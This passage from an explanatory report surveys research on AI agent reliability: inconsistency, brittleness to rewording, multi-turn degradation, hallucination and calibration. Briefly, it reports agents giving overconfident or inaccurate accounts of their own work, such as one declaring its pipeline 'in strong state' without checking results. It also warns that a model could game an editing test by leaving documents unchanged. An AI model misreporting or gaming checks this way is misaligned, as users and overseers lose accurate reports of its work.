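The two agents from the previous section both succeed 75% of the time, but their error-incoherence differs. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, Agent B averages 0.75 on every task, because it has a 75% chance of succeeding at each one. Its bias² is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its total error is their sum, 0.25. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.1875/0.25, or 75%. Agent A always fails the same tasks, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero.

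Hägele and colleagues applied this calculation to SWE-bench, where agents repair real software and each unit test either passes or fails. They also applied a version suited to probabilities to two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge). Another set of questions covered safety, such as how a model responds to being switched off. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, generally with at least 30 runs per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance in those results comes from changes to the input.

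The clearest result is that, on every type of task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than the rest, although both groups were about equally accurate. But raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

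The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of their error.

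In a strongly critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objected that "incoherence" is a misleading name for a ratio, because a model that almost never fails still counts as highly incoherent if its few failures are inconsistent. For example, if Agent B's chance of success rose from 75% to 95% on every task, its error would fall from 25% to 5%, but its error-incoherence would rise from 75% to 95%. RobertM also argued that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments, and that none of the experiments justified conclusions about superintelligent AI. A commenter added that varied behaviour can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

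One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hasty blog post about the paper but defended the paper itself. He called the link between incoherence and length "extremely robust" and the link with size complex, since incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three main settings. Those two were the toy experiment and a survey of people's opinions, which are weak evidence on whether larger language models fail less predictably. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues accordingly describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

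The finding about length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. A long argument may support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, whichever model writes it, so the extra variance may come partly from the questions. The models were also leading ones in mid-2025 but no longer are. Still, the result suggests that someone who gives an agent a long task should not assume that a success or a failure will repeat.

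### A model that always gives the same wrong answer

Removing all this variation would not make an agent reliable. An agent C could run on a deterministic server and still handle only 75% of requests correctly, with no visible pattern to which exact requests succeed. It might book a trip to Lisbon from Friday to Monday correctly, but buy one ticket instead of two every time the user asks for Saturday to Tuesday.

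In repeated tests, agent C would get the same scores as agent A. But agent A's user can learn which kinds of booking to make by hand, while agent C's user learns only about requests that someone has already tried. A new request to agent C has a 25% chance of failing, as with agent B, and if it fails, trying again gives the same wrong booking.

Determinism does help the developer of agent C. After a complaint, the developer can replay the purchase exactly, find the step that went wrong and check that a fix works. If agent B's developer made a fix and the same request then succeeded three times, the developer could not easily tell whether the fix had worked or the agent had just been lucky.

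### What can be removed, and at what price

Random sampling is the easiest cause to remove. Setting the temperature to zero eliminates it without slowing the model, but the text becomes duller and accuracy may suffer, and some services do not offer the setting. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference is harmful and that variability is valuable in itself.

Numerical differences can also be removed, but only by the server's operator, who has to accept slower responses or buy more hardware. The operator also has to keep the same chips and software for as long as anyone needs the results to repeat. That may be worthwhile for testing an agent or investigating an accident. It helps little with an ordinary booking, because the agent could repeat the same mistake every time.

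Nobody can fully remove the differences in the path an agent takes, because prices, web pages and other people's actions change while it works. For tests, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what each tool returned and replaying it. This keeps conditions the same, but doesn't test how the agent copes when they change. In live use, a developer can put the riskiest steps in ordinary code, so that the booking agent always reserves a cancellable room before it pays for flights. The agent then can't buy the flights first, even when the last two seats on the only affordable flight are about to sell out.

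## Brittleness: why small changes in a request cause failure

An agent is brittle if it fails after a change that leaves the task the same. For example, it might book a trip to Lisbon correctly when the user writes "Three nights in Lisbon for two people", but buy only one ticket when the user writes "My wife and I want three nights in Lisbon".

A tester has to run each wording several times to tell brittleness from other causes of failure. If both wordings succeed about six times in ten, the agent is inconsistent, but the wording isn't the cause. If one succeeds ten times out of ten and the other only twice, the agent is brittle. If every wording always fails, the agent probably lacks the knowledge or skill for the task. Attackers also exploit brittleness, for example by planting hostile instructions in a page that an agent reads, but this section covers failures on ordinary requests from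 people who want the agent to succeed.

### Rewordings and irrelevant facts

Much of the early evidence came from school mathematics problems. By 2024, researchers had found that reordering the facts in a problem could lower accuracy by over 30%, and that adding one clause could lower it by up to 65% on the benchmark GSM-Symbolic. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied each kind of change, at increasing strengths, to the 100 problems from which GSM-Symbolic was built. Irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also mostly handled new wording and formatting.

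Models still struggle with harder problems and stranger changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Substituted terms reduced accuracy only slightly, but distorted syntax and unusual visual layouts reduced it a lot, especially for models with downloadable weights. Two of these models lost about half their accuracy on average. Most closed models were robust, though Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Few people would write a request this way, but an agent may well encounter garbled text in a badly converted PDF.

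An agent's tools can be brittle too. In the Princeton study, one model lost almost a third of its accuracy on questions that required searching when they were paraphrased. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, traced a similar loss to the search itself. They rewrote 750 factual questions as lists of conversational clues. A standard keyword search found 46% of the passages needed for the answer when given the original questions, but only 19% when given the clues. Search methods that first used a model to pick out the names and key terms were much less sensitive to the rewording. A developer can therefore remove some brittleness by changing the search tool rather than the model.

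### Why the wording matters

One explanation is that brittleness comes from pre-training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the input and the right answer are all common, even if the task has one correct answer regardless of probability. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, such as decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet.

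In a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but wrong. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages when they were probable sentences, but 13% when they were improbable strings of words. When it had to reverse the order of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

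This is good evidence because the researchers changed the probability of the text while keeping the difficulty of the task about the same. The models are old, however, and in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group found that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did far better than those models on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate on probable text and needed less reasoning there. If the same explanation holds, accuracy should also be lower in languages with little text online, though the group worked in English.

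A model may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on most training examples but differs from the rule the task requires. School mathematics problems rarely contain numbers that the solution does not need, so a model can do well by using every number it finds. Such a shortcut would explain why an irrelevant clause caused so many errors, but a fall in accuracy does not prove that a model learned it.

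Long inputs add a different problem, because relevant text can have less influence on the output. When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a relevant token gets 1,000 times the weight of each irrelevant one. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets half the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 1%. A real model applies attention many times and can learn to favour relevant tokens more strongly, so the relevant token's share is likely to fall as the input grows, but the size of the drop can vary.

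Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells software for selecting what goes into a model's context, so it has an interest in this result. The size of the decline varies widely by model. According to a blog post, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding items in an input of a million tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%.

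Agents can also fail when the information they need is still in the context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews research on web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated useless actions. Attention may contribute, but the agents' own record of failed steps could also have misled them.

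### A request spread over several messages

People often give a request piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects a model's work, using 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks, each split into pieces. One request was to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then mentions Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, and only then says how long each should play.

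The requests were for Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, answers to school mathematics problems, table captions and document summaries. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, so it could answer if the tested model asked a question. The researchers tested 15 models ten times on each request under three conditions, which produced over 200,000 conversations.

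When a model got all the pieces as a list in one message, it averaged 95% of its score on the original request, so the rewording did little damage. When the pieces came one at a time, scores were 39% lower than with the original request, and every model did worse on every kind of task. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the request into just two messages lowered scores.

Laban and colleagues divided the decline into lost aptitude and added unreliability. They measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a request, roughly its score on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same request now differed by about 50 points out of 100.

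The division between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are measured. In four of the six kinds of task, each attempt scores either 0 or 100. If a model succeeds ten times out of ten with the complete request and five times out of ten in conversation, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The whole loss counts as unreliability, even though the user's chance of success has halved. The result still shows that the models could often do the work, which is why starting again can help.

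The models tended to answer before they had all the facts. They filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points for complete requests. But unreliability stayed at around 30 points in conversations, where one different token early on can still change everything after it.

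The simulated users were artificial, since few people reveal exactly one fact per message. But other features of the test favoured the models. Every conversation eventually supplied all the facts, and the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that a model got credit for its best answer at any point. The decline also depends on the task. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it a few sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because new sentences did not change the translation of earlier ones. Planning a trip is different, because learning that one traveller cannot manage stairs may rule out the hotel and so change the budget for the flights.

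### How newer models do

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later reran the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The drop in accuracy was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

Handa and Azad found a smaller decline, 11.7% on average, when ten models answered factual questions with the help of a search tool. As in the original study, most of the change was in unreliability, which rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points. The average score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, fell by 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

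Users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests this with conversations that always end with the same request as the original benchmark. Along the way, the user reveals facts late, corrects earlier ones, or moves on from a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

| Task | Complete request | Facts revealed late | Facts corrected | Task switched | All three |
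|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Search | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Giving facts late lowered scores only slightly in mathematics but greatly in search, perhaps because an agent that searches too early fills its context with irrelevant results. Switching tasks lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. The software results cover only 50 tasks, so a six-point difference is three tasks. Some other models' scores, including GPT-5.1's, fell to zero on software repair. GPT-5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, so its score partly reflects that limit.

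Other studies from 2026 mostly agree. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, six models wrote programs whose requirements grew over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later messages rarely restored it. In *ThReadMed-QA*, which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75 on the first question and 59 on the third, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. *MIRAGE*, which tested whether agents still used earlier evidence correctly as a conversation grew, is an exception. GPT-5 was almost unaffected, although several open models declined sharply.

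The size of the decline therefore depends on the model, the task and the number of messages. The decline has shrunk since 2025, but users still cannot tell from a high score on complete requests how well a model will do in conversation.

### Damaged documents and uneven ability

Someone who gives a model a document to edit may not notice a mistake for weeks. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such mistakes without writing a correct answer for every edit. They asked 19 models to change a real document and then, in a fresh session, to reverse the change. In one case, a model split an accounts ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them back in date order. If both edits were perfect, the result would match the original ledger.

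After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document's score fell by at least ten points out of 100 in a single change and reversal. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice, whereas the best models mostly corrupted content without removing it.

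Unrelated files in the context made the damage worse. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for those of about 10,000.

These figures come from tests that used demanding edits and simple software. Giving the models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores slightly, but better software around the models might have raised them. Models have also improved quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5.

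Results varied greatly by type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code with almost no damage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields tested. Models did worse on recipes and fiction, and often on specialised formats such as music notation. Uneven training is a likely cause, since code is plentiful online and developers can check it automatically during reinforcement learning, but the study did not test this directly.

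Models also differ in their strengths. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped difficult conversations by which models failed them. In one group of ten conversations, where users revised instructions or referred to something said much earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded every time and the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time. The researchers found this group by looking for such differences, so it may overstate the usual gap between models.

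People expect similar tasks to need similar skills, so a model's uneven ability makes it hard to guess which tasks are safe to delegate. Someone who can convert 328°C to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, can also multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got the first right and the second wrong. An agent that books weekend trips perfectly may fail when the user wants to fly into Lisbon and home from Porto.

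A short trial can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48 and Kimi K2.5 to 64. The safest guide to how a model will perform is a record of success on the same kind of task at the same length.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to restate the whole request. Laban and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this on four kinds of task.

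| How the user gave the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Ending the conversation with a list of everything the user had said recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost. Giving it the same list in a new conversation recovered over 90%, probably because the context no longer contained its earlier wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have said into one request, then use that request to start a new conversation. However, the lists in the experiment were complete, and a model's own summary may leave something out.

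Restating the request also helps newer models. Tack and colleagues added a correct statement of the current request to every message in conversations where the user had switched tasks. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it was given a complete request. In Handa and Azad's study, restating the request removed the whole decline for search methods that first extract key terms, but only part of it for other methods.

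Developers could instead train models on many phrasings of each task, or on conversations that reveal it gradually. *SeDT* (2026) objects that such training needs specially prepared data and has to be repeated for every new model or field. Laban, Schnabel and Neville suggest turning their editing tasks into training exercises, but warn that a model could learn to score well by leaving the document unchanged, since it would then have nothing to reverse.

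Asking questions would prevent some wrong assumptions. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a benchmark of vague instructions on which models tended to invent missing details when they should have asked for them. But each question adds a message to the conversation, and models do worse when facts arrive over several messages. A sensible design therefore asks the questions first, then gives the answers to a model that starts a new conversation. For the trip to Lisbon, the planner can ask about luggage and stairs, then send the searcher one complete brief that includes the user's own words. The searcher then has all the facts without the planner's earlier guesses.

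## Calibration: whether a model knows when it is wrong

Even with a complete brief, the searcher in the Lisbon example will sometimes report a wrong fare. The error does little harm if the searcher adds that it is unsure, because the booker can open the airline's page before paying. But an agent's stated confidence helps only if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong, and good calibration alone does not ensure that.

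### An accurate 80% that helps nobody

An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and reports "80% confident" after every one is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence equals its success rate. But a user with 100 finished tasks, 20 of them wrong, can't use these reports to choose which ones to check, so the agent's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A second agent also succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, but it reports 99% confidence after every success and 95% after every failure. It is poorly calibrated, because its confidence averages about 98% and its success rate is only 80%. Yet a user who checks every task marked 95% will find all 20 mistakes.

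The second agent is much easier to fix, because anyone with a record of its past results can see that "95%" means failure. Recalibration fixes it by replacing each stated confidence with the past success rate at that confidence. This can't help the first agent, which gives every task the same number. Better discrimination requires information about each attempt.

### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model produces, usually with no sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

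Their explanation starts from the premise that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if software marks a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

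err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and how often those statements occur in the source of the training data. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. With δ at zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of the statements in a test on birthdays must get at least 19.5% of birthdays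 wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misclassify a statement. If the model marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test, where its share is 1/(2|E|). If the model marks a valid statement as an error, it has given the statement too little probability. When δ is zero, the statements it rates low still have the correct total probability. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

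The second premise is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. The method takes the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. It should rarely get a capital city wrong, because each one appears many times in the data.

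The third premise is that evaluation after pre-training rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. A model that can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly scores 70 if it says "I don't know" to the rest, but 73 on average if it guesses and is right a tenth of the time. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so a change that reduces hallucination can appear to make a model worse.

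The first two premises rest on proofs, but these cover only base models and set only a minimum for some kinds of error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, for example, although most real references appear many times online. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such references, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. The mathematics also takes the training data as its standard of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. An airfare from an old web page would therefore still count as a fact after the airline had raised the fare.

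The third premise is harder to test. These benchmarks clearly reward guessing, but we don't know how much of the hallucination in today's models results from that.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They treat a model as a computable function that gives an output for every input. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, which another computable function supplies, and that the model learns only from examples of questions with their answers. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

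The proof uses a method called diagonalization. It starts with two numbered lists, one of all the models, including each model at every stage of training, and one of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A slight change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

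Xu and colleagues constructed the correct answers in this proof to contradict the models. The theorem therefore shows that no model can be right under every possible set of correct answers, which is much weaker than showing that a model must often be wrong about the questions people ask. They also list some real problems that take too long for any current model to compute reliably, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet when n is large.

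Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but users might never ask one. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. But developers often lack the necessary data for one-off facts such as birthdays.

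Another reply is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe a simple program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets outside knowledge, for example from a search engine, as most agents do.

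The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A model cannot answer every question and always be right, but it can avoid falsehoods by declining some questions. The practical question is how many right answers it must also withhold.

The inequality implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ, which Kalai and colleagues call miscalibration. But δ concerns how closely the model's text matches its training data, not the confidence it states to a user. A model can say "I don't know" far more often than people do online and still be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

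### A score that rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers and stating the rule in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

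| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The same calculation can guide an agent that spends money. Suppose that booking the right flights without asking saves the user €5 worth of trouble, while a wrong non-refundable booking wastes €420. An error costs 84 times what a success saves, so the agent should book without asking only if it is more than 98.8% sure.

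In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four leading models from late 2025, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | With the remedy | Score when an error costs 1 and the model knows it | With the remedy |
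|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the new rule, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. When the rule deducted 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have scored higher by answering nothing.

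A model can abstain more often without following the threshold it was given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the threshold at 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The threshold still made almost no difference when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

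Other tests suggest that wording often matters more than the rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B rarely declined to answer with a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, but readily declined with most of 20 paraphrases when the instructions demanded complete certainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering despite heavy penalties, even when the prompt told them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer.

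A developer can avoid this problem by having ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 if the software first recalibrated the confidence on the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, the software did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75. A developer would therefore need records from the kind of task the agent will do.

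### How often current models admit ignorance

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to the firm, the best score had reached 33 by the time of GPT-5.5. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 67. The firm has removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

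Much of this progress comes from models answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5, which had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, is 86%.

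Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, which shows that a model does not need wide knowledge to decline questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is a good sign only alongside high accuracy.

### Agents judging their own work

To judge whether it has completed a task correctly, an agent has to assess a whole series of actions, not just whether it remembers a fact. Agents have done this badly on programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. They then asked a new agent on the same model to estimate the probability that each finished repair was correct. This agent could read the code but not run the tests.

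| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate | Discrimination after the work | Discrimination before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and their discrimination was little better than guessing. The agents in the last column, which saw only the task and the original code, did slightly better than those that saw the finished repair, perhaps because a neat repair looks convincing. With only 100 tasks, though, the difference could be due to chance.

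Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less confident. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The repair failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered confidence in good and bad repairs by about the same amount. Recalibrating the ordinary reviewer's numbers shrank the average gap between confidence and success much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, but the reviewer still couldn't pick out the bad repairs. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that the instruction helped them tell the two apart, though again the sample is too small to be sure.

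Agents that search for information seem to judge their results better than programming agents do. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. Confidence at the last step had an average discrimination of 0.85. One possible reason is that a search agent can often find a page that confirms its answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run the code.

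Halfway through a task, however, discrimination was no higher than 0.60. Agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so their early confidence often concerned a search they later dropped. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than stepping in midway.

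An agent that is too optimistic partway through a task can also waste a lot of work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a machine-learning method. The agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" without comparing its average score, about 17, with the 3,395 scored by the method it was meant to beat.

Training can improve this kind of self-assessment. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state the probability that it would eventually succeed at each step of a game or a simulated shopping task. The main reward was the Brier score, which the Princeton study also used. If the true chance of success is 70%, the expected reward for stating a probability c is 0.79 − (c − 0.7)², which is highest when the model states 70%.

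After the model trained on recorded runs, discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. Part of this gain came from simple clues, since step number and output length alone predicted success about as well in two of the three environments. In a separate experiment with live runs, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It mostly learned which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder, and a user needs that information to decide whether to trust a particular booking.

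### What the booker should recheck

Suppose the searcher sends the booker ten claims about fares, times, luggage and the hotel, and two are wrong. The booker has time to recheck three. If the searcher states 80% confidence in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but the booker has to pick at random and has only a 7% chance of finding both mistakes. If the searcher gives the two wrong claims the lowest confidence, the booker can check those first and find both. The searcher therefore has to state its confidence in each claim separately, because the booker can't tell from one figure for the whole report which claims to check first.

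Calibration also matters because some mistakes cost more than others. A 40% chance of being wrong about a €20 breakfast puts €8 at risk, while a 10% chance of being wrong about €420 flights puts €42 at risk. The booker should therefore check the flights first, although the searcher is more confident about them. If the searcher were actually right 99% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the flights would put only about €4 at risk, and the booker should check the breakfast first. The same problem arises when two searchers run on different models and "90%" corresponds to a different accuracy in each. The developer can correct this by recalibrating each searcher on its own past results.

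Even then, the booker should verify any claim that is quick to check and would have serious consequences if wrong, however confident the searcher is. For example, it should always compare the total on the payment page with the user's budget. Confidence is more useful for claims that take longer to verify, such as whether the hotel has step-free access, because the booker may have to write to the hotel and wait for a reply.

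## Error accumulation: why long tasks fail more often

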